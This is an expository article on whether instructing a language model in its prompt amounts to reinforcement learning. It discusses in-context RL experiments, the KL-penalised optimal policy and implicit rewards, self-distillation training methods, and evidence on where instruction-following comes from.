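# In-context learning and reinforcement learning in language models: whether instructing a model in the prompt amounts to reinforcement learning

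## What do in-context learning, reinforcement learning and instruction-following each mean?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text it conditions on, including the prompt and its own earlier output. Changing either can change how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main methods for changing the weights. Writing an instruction is the everyday method for changing the context, and some researchers now describe part of what happens in the context as RL too. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that RL emerges while a model is in use if the prompt contains its earlier answers with a score beside each. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of prompt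 in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* and concluded that the model mostly imitates the text in its prompt.

### A language model as a policy

In RL, a policy is the rule a learner uses to pick actions. For a language model, Song and colleagues take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy is then the set of probabilities $\pi_\theta(y \mid c)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each possible output $y$ in context $c$.

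Training changes the parameters $\theta$, which can change the policy in every context at once. A prompt changes the context $c$ but not $\theta$. Both alter the probabilities of outputs.

Developers set the weights $\theta$ in stages. In pretraining, they adjust them so that the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this is a different skill from doing what a user asks. When they built InstructGPT from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, they added instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of instructions and good responses, using a set of about 13,000 prompts.

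The team then used RL from human preferences. Labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, the team trained a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and an RL algorithm adjusted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Much RL training of this kind includes a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before RL.

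Developers also run RL on tasks where a program can check the answer. On a math problem, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one, and on a coding exercise it is the share of unit tests that the model's code passes. The only correct solutions used in this training are ones the model produces itself.

### Evaluation and instruction

These two kinds of RL training have the same parts. The learner acts, it receives a reward for the action, and a rule then changes the policy so that actions with high reward become more probable. The reward is a number for how good the output was. REINFORCE, one of the simplest such rules, appears in Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, in this form: sample $N$ outputs $y_i$ for a prompt $x$, collect their rewards $r_i$, and change the weights by

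$$\Delta\theta = \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(r_i - b), \qquad \text{where } g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient $g_i$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y_i$ more likely, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. The formula uses the model's attempts and their rewards, but not the correct answer. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the two successful attempts more likely and the two failed ones less likely.

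Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on RL, say that RL differs most sharply from other kinds of learning in that its feedback evaluates the learner's actions instead of giving the correct ones. Evaluative feedback shows how good an action was, but not whether another would have been better. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, which is the same whatever the learner did. If a pupil multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, a mark of zero is evaluative and leaves the pupil to look for the answer, while "56" is instructive. An RL learner therefore has to explore by trying actions it does not yet have reason to prefer, while a supervised learner does not.

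The instruction "answer in French" comes before the model has written anything, and it stays the same whatever the model writes. It is less specific than a label, since many French sentences would satisfy it, but it still describes the right output and does not evaluate what the model wrote. By Sutton and Barto's distinction, an instruction is therefore not a reward, and giving one is not RL.

That would settle the matter quickly if everyone used the narrow definition of RL. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines RL algorithms broadly, as learning algorithms for sequential decision-making problems, and includes imitation learning. By that definition, a model that copies an expert's moves from its context is doing RL, and the disagreement between Song's group and Kwon's mostly disappears. The narrow definition is more useful here because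 it leaves a question to investigate.

### What in-context learning covers

In-context learning (ICL) is a change in a model's behaviour on a task that comes from examples or other information in the context, while the weights stay fixed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared three conditions: "zero-shot", with a plain-language instruction and no demonstrations; "one-shot", with one demonstration; and "few-shot", with as many demonstrations as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot, so demonstrations added only 3.5 points at most.

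*The Prompt Report* (2024) quotes a passage in which GPT-3's developers left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch in these cases or recognises patterns from its training. This uncertainty also applies to the dispute about RL in the prompt.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use the term much more broadly in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They propose that training a model on sequences whose earlier parts help it predict later parts produces some kind of ICL. Examples include translating "goodbye" after seeing "hello" and "thank you" paired with their French equivalents, and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. Instruction-following, which means producing the output that a request in the context describes, also counts. It is therefore safe to call instruction-following a form of ICL, but this reveals little about how the model follows instructions.

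### Four things a prompt can contain

The Game of 24, a puzzle that Song and colleagues used, illustrates the differences. The player must combine four numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach 24. In this example, the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6.

- An instruction states the rules and asks for a solution.
- Worked examples show other puzzles of the same kind, each with its solution.
- A request to reason step by step asks for a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) separates prompts that demonstrate such reasoning, which are worked examples of a richer sort, from the bare request "Let's think step by step".
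- Past attempts with scores show what the model itself tried on this puzzle. It might have written (4 + 1) × 6 − 1, which makes 29, and (6 − 1) × 4 + 1, which makes 21. With ten points for reaching 24 and one point off for each unit of distance, the scores are 5 and 7.

Only the scored attempts have the form of an RL problem. They contain the learner's own actions and an evaluation of each, but not the solution, 4 × 6 × 1 × 1. RL also requires a change that makes rewarded actions more likely, and whether that happens has to be tested by experiment. Researchers use the term in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) for improvement that comes from a record of the model's own attempts and their rewards in its context, while its weights stay fixed. The record of a single attempt, including the model's actions and observations, is called a trajectory.

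The border with worked examples is less clear than the list suggests. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues got their best results when they kept only the successful attempts in the prompt, which made it look just like a set of worked examples. They maintain that this is still RL, because the model had to find those examples by exploring and no expert supplied them. But the experimenters' code removed the failures, so much of the preference for rewarded actions came from the code, and the model could get by on imitating what remained. Song and colleagues, discussing other systems that select high-scoring attempts in this way, place them nearer to supervised learning than to RL. The loop of model and filter can qualify as RL even if the model itself isn't doing RL.

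Prompts in the published experiments also combine examples, rewards and instructions. For the Game of 24, Song and colleagues gave the model the rules, five solved puzzles, its past attempts with the word "Reward" before each score, and an instruction either to try something different from every earlier response or to build on the best-scoring ones. For ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science tasks, Kwon and colleagues told the model to imitate higher-scoring behaviour and avoid repeating lower-scoring behaviour. If a model improves under such a prompt, it may have learned from the rewards, or it may equally have followed the instruction about how to use the scores.

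### What "amounts to RL" can mean

The weakest reading is only that a prompted model behaves like an RL learner. Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test". They treated the model as a black box and checked whether its answers improve as scored attempts accumulate, and whether performance drops when they shorten the context or leave out the rewards.

The claim that prompting amounts to RL can also be read as a claim about the optimal policy. RL training aims for the policy that earns the most reward or, with a KL penalty, the one that best balances reward against staying close to the reference model. On this reading, prompting amounts to RL if it produces the policy that such training would have reached for some choice of reward, even if the two procedures have no steps in common.

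The most demanding reading concerns internal computation. Moeini and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a network's forward pass, the calculation that turns its input into an output, implements an RL algorithm and runs it on the context. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the context, can have weights that make it add up past outputs in proportion to their scores, much as REINFORCE does. They present this as a proof of what the architecture can do, and state that it does not establish that ICL optimises the KL-penalised objective.

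A model can do reinforcement learning in the behavioural sense without doing it in the computational sense. For example, a model that copies its highest-scoring attempt with small random changes will improve for a while and pass much of the duck test, even though nothing inside it resembles a policy update.

### Three accounts and their predictions

When a model improves as its prompt fills with scored attempts, one possible explanation is that it is running a reinforcement learning process within the context, where the scores act as rewards and change its policy.

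Another account is that the model recognises and imitates patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that ICL can be read as pattern completion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples in the prompt as activating the right knowledge already in the weights. On this account, the attempts help because they are relevant text, and the numbers beside them hardly matter.

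The remaining account is that the model follows instructions, as earlier training taught it to. If the prompt asks for a higher score, the model tries to produce output that would get one, using the scores as relevant information. On this account, the model need not have learned to follow instructions through RL. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that RL from human feedback particularly improves a model's ability to work from a task description alone, but Lampinen and colleagues observe that base models already adapt to instructions to some degree.

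The accounts disagree about what should follow from four changes:

| Change | RL inside the context | Imitation and pattern recognition | Trained instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the scores, so that good attempts carry low ones | Improvement stops or reverses | Little change, since the attempts are the same | Answers get worse if the prompt asks for a higher score; otherwise little change |
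| Remove the scores | Improvement disappears | Little change | The model loses only what it gained by acting on a request about the scores |
| Leave the scores as they are, but tell the model that low ones are good | The model still moves towards high scores | Little change | The model moves towards its low-scoring attempts |
| Use a model that had no RL training | Improvement remains if pretraining alone can create the process; otherwise it disappears | Improvement remains | Improvement weakens, and instruction tuning without RL restores much of it |

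These predictions are for pure versions of each account, and a real model may well be a mixture. The most familiar test is flipping the rewards, and its results conflict. Monea and colleagues found that almost no gain remained with flipped rewards, while Kwon and colleagues found that most of it did.

Removing the scores is a weaker test than it seems, because a capable model can still read two of its old programs and judge which is better.

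The most direct way to separate RL from instruction-following is to tell the model that low scores are good. A defender of the RL account could reply that this sentence defines the reward, which the model then pursues. That reply is fair, but it means the RL account now makes the same prediction as the instruction-following account, so only evidence from inside the model could tell them apart.

Song and colleagues hypothesize that a pretrained language model can already adapt to a new task from the rewards it receives there, without any RL training. The alternative is that this ability requires meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains a network across many tasks so that the trained network itself adapts to new ones in this way. The experiments so far are weak evidence on this question, because Monea and colleagues ran their main tests on instruction-tuned models, and several of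 the models that Kwon and colleagues tested are also instruction-tuned.

A model that still improves when experimenters replace the scores in its prompt with random numbers may be doing RL, because language models sometimes improve under actual RL training, with weight updates, when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that trained two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and the outcomes differed. In a separate comparison, inputs made of random tokens with no cue to the task brought little improvement. Some of what looks like learning from reward evidently comes from the starting model and the text it sees, even when the weights change. A model whose performance doesn't change with random scores is therefore weaker evidence against RL than one whose performance doesn't change with flipped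 scores, which should push an RL learner in the wrong direction.

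## Is giving an instruction mathematically the same as giving a reward?

Practically every prompt produces a policy that is optimal for some reward, as algebra alone is enough to show. A typing error in the prompt or random damage to the weights also produces such a policy, so the claim is much less informative than it sounds.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt $x$. RL training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

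$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the replies. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the solution step by step.

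Both terms are averages over replies drawn from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator's values need not add up to 1 across all replies, so they are not probabilities. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes this and defines a proper policy:

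$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the reward and the reference policy but not on $\pi$, so the choice of policy doesn't affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. Therefore, $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

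The formula multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one reply's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, its probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the other's. The derivation lets $\pi$ be any set of probabilities, but a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$, and training may stop before reaching it.

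### Why the optimum looks like Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule has the same form, multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. In their example, $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

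Later papers have adopted this reading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the trained model as an approximate Bayesian update of the pretrained one, where the reward specifies the log-likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories and notes that the mathematics is the same as in variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

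Korbak's group also argued that RL is the wrong framework even for the training. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, a failure they call distribution collapse. Generative Distributional Control, which also pulls the model towards a target distribution but does not maximise a reward, gets comparable results. They concluded that the training succeeds because it matches the target distribution, and that it just happens to fit the description of RL as well.

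That argument is about the objective, and the training procedure is still ordinary RL. Prompting is conditioning by construction, because the model produces probabilities given the text in its context, and the optimum of KL-penalised RL resembles conditioning too. The resemblance is as much a reason to call RL training a kind of prompting as to call prompting a kind of RL.

### The implicit reward of an instruction

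Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to $x$, so it doesn't affect which reply gets the higher reward. The paper proves that two rewards that differ only by such a term have the same optimal policy. Its method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses this inversion to train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

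Nothing in the algebra requires $\pi^*$ to have come from training. Let the model with an instruction $c$ in its prompt play the part of $\pi^*$, and the same model without it play the part of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The instruction then has an implicit reward, up to a constant:

$$r_c(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives $\pi(y \mid x, c)$, with $Z(x) = 1$, so the prompted policy is exactly the optimum for $r_c$. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that, for a trained model, the log-ratio is a reward for which the policy is already optimal.

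Bayes' rule gives a possible interpretation of $r_c$. If the model's probabilities all came from one consistent joint distribution over instructions and replies, the ratio would equal $P(c \mid x, y)/P(c \mid x)$. The implicit reward would measure how much more likely the instruction becomes once the reply is known. For instance, a very short answer is evidence that somebody asked for brevity. Real models need not be consistent in this way, so this interpretation is not part of the proof.

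### A worked example

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a question, and the instruction is "be brief". With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are as follows:

| Reply | Probability without the instruction | Probability with it | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 |

Re-weighting the first set of probabilities recovers the second. Multiplying 0.6 by $e^{-1.10}$ gives 0.2, multiplying 0.3 by $e^{0}$ leaves 0.3, and multiplying 0.1 by $e^{1.61}$ gives 0.5. These add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. Adding 2 to all three rewards would give the same probabilities, because rescaling removes any common factor. Choosing $\beta = 2$ would double the rewards to −2.20, 0 and 3.22 without changing the policy, so the size of an implicit reward can be interpreted only relative to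 $\beta$.

Comparing three policies on the objective $J$, with these rewards, shows what "optimal" means here:

| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original probabilities | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Always give the short reply | 1.61 | 2.30 | −0.69 |
| Use the prompted probabilities | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0 |

Always giving the short reply gets the most reward, but its KL penalty is larger than that reward. The prompted policy's reward minus its penalty is zero, which is the highest possible total because $\log Z(x) = 0$.

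The implicit reward measures how much the instruction changed a reply's probability, not how likely the reply now is. Suppose a weaker instruction had moved the probabilities only to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The short reply would still have the highest implicit reward, at 0.69, but the model would still give the long reply most often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about KL-penalised training. If the reference policy gives the worse of two replies a sufficiently higher probability, the optimal policy also makes that reply more likely, even though the better reply has the higher reward.

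### Why the identity proves so little

The derivation used only one fact about "be brief": it changed the probabilities of replies without making any impossible reply possible or any possible reply impossible. Mathematically, the two policies have the same support. Language models satisfy this condition almost automatically, because their output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability.

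So anything that changes a model's outputs has an implicit reward. Suppose a string of random characters in the prompt changes the probabilities of three possible outputs from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The implicit rewards are −0.69, 0.69 and 0, and the new policy is optimal for them. The same holds for an instruction to insult the user. If the identity shows that telling a model to "be brief" is RL, it also shows that adding random characters to the prompt is RL.

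Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for single tokens in *From r to Q*. A Q-function gives the total future reward expected from an action. They show that any language model is the optimal "soft" Q-function (the version used with a KL or entropy term) for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. They are interested in how to train the model so that its implicit reward agrees with what people prefer.

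A model also cannot fail by this standard. If it misreads "be brief" and writes longer replies, the formula gives a reward for length, and the model is optimal for that reward even though the user wanted a short answer. The implicit reward matches the user's request only when the model follows instructions well, and that ability is what needs to be explained.

In RL training, the reward comes from outside the model and exists before the policy changes. The "reward" for an instruction can be calculated only from the model's policies with and without that instruction, so it only describes how the model already behaved in each case.

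A reward can be optimised without changing the language model's weights, so fixed weights are not the real obstacle to treating an instruction as a reward. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate scorer to predict, from a partly written reply, what reward the finished reply will get. At each step they multiply the frozen model's next-token probabilities by the exponential of a constant times that prediction, then rescale. They prove that, if the predictions are accurate, the result is the unique optimum of a token-by-token version of the KL-penalised objective. One of their rewards was the logarithm of the reply's length, which they chose in advance, whereas an instruction has no such independently chosen reward.

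Fixing the reward in advance would make the identity a claim that could be false. Suppose the three replies in the example are 90, 60 and 30 words long, and the reward falls by the same amount for every extra word. The reward must then rise by the same amount from the first reply to the second as from the second to the third. But the implicit rewards rise by 1.10 and then by 1.61, so no choice of $\beta$ makes the prompted policy optimal for this reward. Some other function of length would fit these three numbers, so a serious test would have to use one function for many different questions.

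### Training a model towards its own prompted behaviour

The identity is more useful as a training method than as evidence about prompting. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it already does with one. The prompted model is the teacher and the unprompted model is the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work from 2022. Those earlier versions typically used a fixed context, such as a few examples or behavioural guidelines, and trained the student on text the teacher wrote.

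Their own method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), changes both parts. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an expert's response to it, and a request to answer in its own words, while the student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of that reply. The team shows that this is equivalent to RL where the reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own part of the reward.

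This derivation uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities, but the working version uses forward KL, which averages over the teacher's, because the team found that it worked best. The RL description therefore fits the theory of SDFT better than it fits the program that produced the results.

In one experiment, the team used SDFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model got 89% of answers fully correct, against 80% after ordinary supervised training. On questions that relied on the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. On science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with the 7-billion version and seven points better with the 14-billion version. The method depends on how well the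 model can use a demonstration in its context, and small models do this poorly.

The log-ratio is an implicit reward for everything the prompt changed, including changes nobody wanted. For example, some students began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text, because the teacher, whose prompt did contain a text, had used such phrases. The team had to exclude the first few tokens from training to suppress the habit.

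SDFT is hard to classify under the narrow definition of RL. Its update has the form of an RL update, and the student learns from its own outputs, but an expert supplied the right answer and nothing evaluated the student's attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does use evaluation, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model attempts a problem and receives feedback from the environment, such as a runtime error or a failed test. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its attempt with the feedback in its context. Training raises or lowers each token's probability according to whether the feedback made that token more or less likely.

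In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the context, the log-ratio was negative at the few tokens that caused the mistake and close to zero elsewhere. By contrast, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method, uses one score for the whole reply, so every token gets the same credit or blame.

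Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods on 131 programming-contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. A variant that averaged the log-ratios into one number per reply still did better than GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped as well as the finer credit.

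SDPO as a whole is RL even by the narrow definition. Within SDPO, the prompted model turns the feedback into a signal for each token. It could do this by following the instruction to correct its answer, without running any RL of its own.

### How near is the prompted policy to a reward-optimal one?

Beyond the trivial identity, the theory behind SDFT assumes that a model with a demonstration in its prompt approximates the optimal policy for the task's true reward, which is not derived from the model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this assumption on ToolAlpaca, a benchmark in which the model must choose the correct call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. The researchers read 50 of the prompted model's chains of thought and found all of them valid. The prompted model's KL divergence from the unprompted model was 0.68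 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations.

The perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration was an expert's response to the same question the model had to answer. Prompting moved the model less than supervised training did, as the divergence figure shows. However, the optimal policy moves less than any other policy with the same reward, and the test included no policy trained by RL. By a rough calculation, a policy must diverge by at least $\ln(1/0.42)$, or about 0.87 nats, on average to go from 42% to 100% success. The reported 0.68 is below this limit, which is impossible if both figures describe whole replies sampled from the model. The figures probably come from different kinds of measurement, so they cannot show how close the prompted policy is to the optimum.

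The SDPO experiments suggest that the initial prompted policy was not the highest-scoring one available. Before training, the model solved 42.5% of the programming problems when its prompt contained the environment's output and, where available, an earlier correct solution of its own. After 60 training steps, it solved 48.3% without this help. The initial prompted policy could still be optimal for an objective with a large KL penalty, under which staying near the reference policy can outweigh a higher score, but nobody has shown that it is.

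Hübotter and colleagues also acknowledge that their log-ratio is a biased signal of the expected reward, while GRPO's is unbiased. How much this matters depends on the model. Mixing the two signals clearly helped Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in that comparison, and slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO alone did worse than GRPO. The identity holds exactly for all of these models, so it cannot explain why the prompted teacher is useful in one and misleading in another. The team's explanation is that larger models make better use of their context.

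## Does the ability to follow instructions come from reinforcement learning?

The ability to follow instructions mostly does not come from reinforcement learning. RL training makes models follow instructions more reliably, but supervised training achieves much of the same effect, and base models already have a good deal of the ability. If only RL-trained models followed instructions, that would be some reason to connect prompting with RL.

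### What RL added to InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three stages. It first used supervised training on example responses, then trained a reward model on labellers' rankings, and finally used that reward model for RL with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues set up this last stage as a bandit problem, meaning that each episode has a single step in which the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a reward.

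Labellers compared the results at each stage and liked the RL model best, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. At the largest size (175 billion parameters), they preferred the RL model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the supervised model about 73% of the time. The few-shot prompt came from a fairly casual search, a contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts.

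A 73% preference is a clear gain for the RL stage over the supervised one. However, the RL stage also had new information, because its reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never used. The experiment shows that rankings and RL together improved on demonstrations alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra data.

The choice of data mattered. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models did about as well as few-shot GPT-3 and worse than the supervised model trained on 13,000 prompts that resembled customers' requests.

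InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. This suggests that the training made existing abilities easier to use.

### Base models with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question. It consists of a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI's models then scored the replies to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. The averages were as follows:

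| Base model | Instruction only | With URIAL | Tuned version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (supervised training and RL) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised training) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (supervised training and RL) |

The team also had the tuned Llama-2-7B write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences were in stylistic words, such as "Hello" and "However", or in refusals and safety warnings. Lin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant.

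This overlap exaggerates how similar the two models are. The base model always saw the tuned model's answer up to that point, so a few early words could have steered it toward the same wording. Similarly, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to work out which moves to change and how.

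*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10. Llama-2-70B still did nearly as well with URIAL as its tuned version, scoring 7.11 against 7.20. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 6.13 with URIAL against 8.00 for its tuned version, and for GPT-4, whose base version scored 6.50 with URIAL against 8.99 for the tuned one.

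For GPT-4, the gap was one point on the first turn and four on the second. The second-turn gap is larger partly because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, though the tuned version still scored 7.73. Adding more examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30.

The tuned models in these comparisons had far more training data than fits in a prompt, so the team also tested both methods with the same examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did almost equally well on the first turn whether the examples were in its prompt or in its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data and was clearly better on the second turn. This fine-tuning was supervised, so its advantage over prompting did not come from RL.

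URIAL's examples may also matter less than they first seemed to. Lin's group always picked the most probable next token and penalised repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that, with these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The written rules in URIAL's prompt made no noticeable difference. The model seems to have picked up an assistant's manner more readily from the examples than from the rules.

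### Tuning without instructions

Zhao's group also removed the questions from URIAL's examples, leaving only the answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94, almost the same as with complete examples. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04. So the answers alone were enough, as long as nothing in the prompt suggested that answers were unrelated to questions.

Hewitt and colleagues found a similar result with training. They fine-tuned models on about 1,000 good responses with the instructions left blank, a method they call "response tuning". A language model then compared these models' answers with those of a model trained on the instructions and responses together, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Response tuning raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 43.3%, although the training never showed the model which response belonged to which instruction.

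The base model already seems able to match responses to instructions. The researchers compared the probability, given an instruction, of the response written for it with that of a good response to a different instruction. The matching response was more probable 80.4% of the time in the base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% of the time in the instruction-tuned version. A base model can rank responses correctly in this way and still not write any of them, if it assigns a higher probability to some other continuation, such as a list of further questions. Response tuning makes responses in general more likely, and the model's existing ranking then favors the one that fits the instruction.

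Even training on responses of the wrong kind helped. Llama-2-7B reached a win rate of 22.9% after fine-tuning on poems and 23.7% after fine-tuning on math word problems. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry model answered in ordinary prose. The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with chess moves.

The team's last experiment involved no training. They wrote three rules by hand:

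- The longer the response, the more likely the model becomes to end it.
- Tokens that the response already contains become less likely.
- The probabilities of 15 words, such as "I" and "should", change by fixed amounts at every step.

The method adds up the rules' scores for each token, multiplies the base model's probability for that token by the exponential of the total, then rescales. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied one token at a time, with a hand-written reward and $\beta = 1$. The win rate rose to 24.4%, and leaving out any one rule lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules takes the instruction into account, so whatever connects the response to the request must come from the base model.

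A win rate of 24% is far below that of a properly tuned model, and many of the answers were poor. Llama-2's pretraining data may also have included instructions paired with responses, which developers increasingly add on purpose. The team repeated the training experiments with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and response tuning raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%. Ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, so a model can learn to connect the two even when developers add no such data.

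### Does an instruction trigger in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a base model to use its in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples, so that the instruction alone triggers it.

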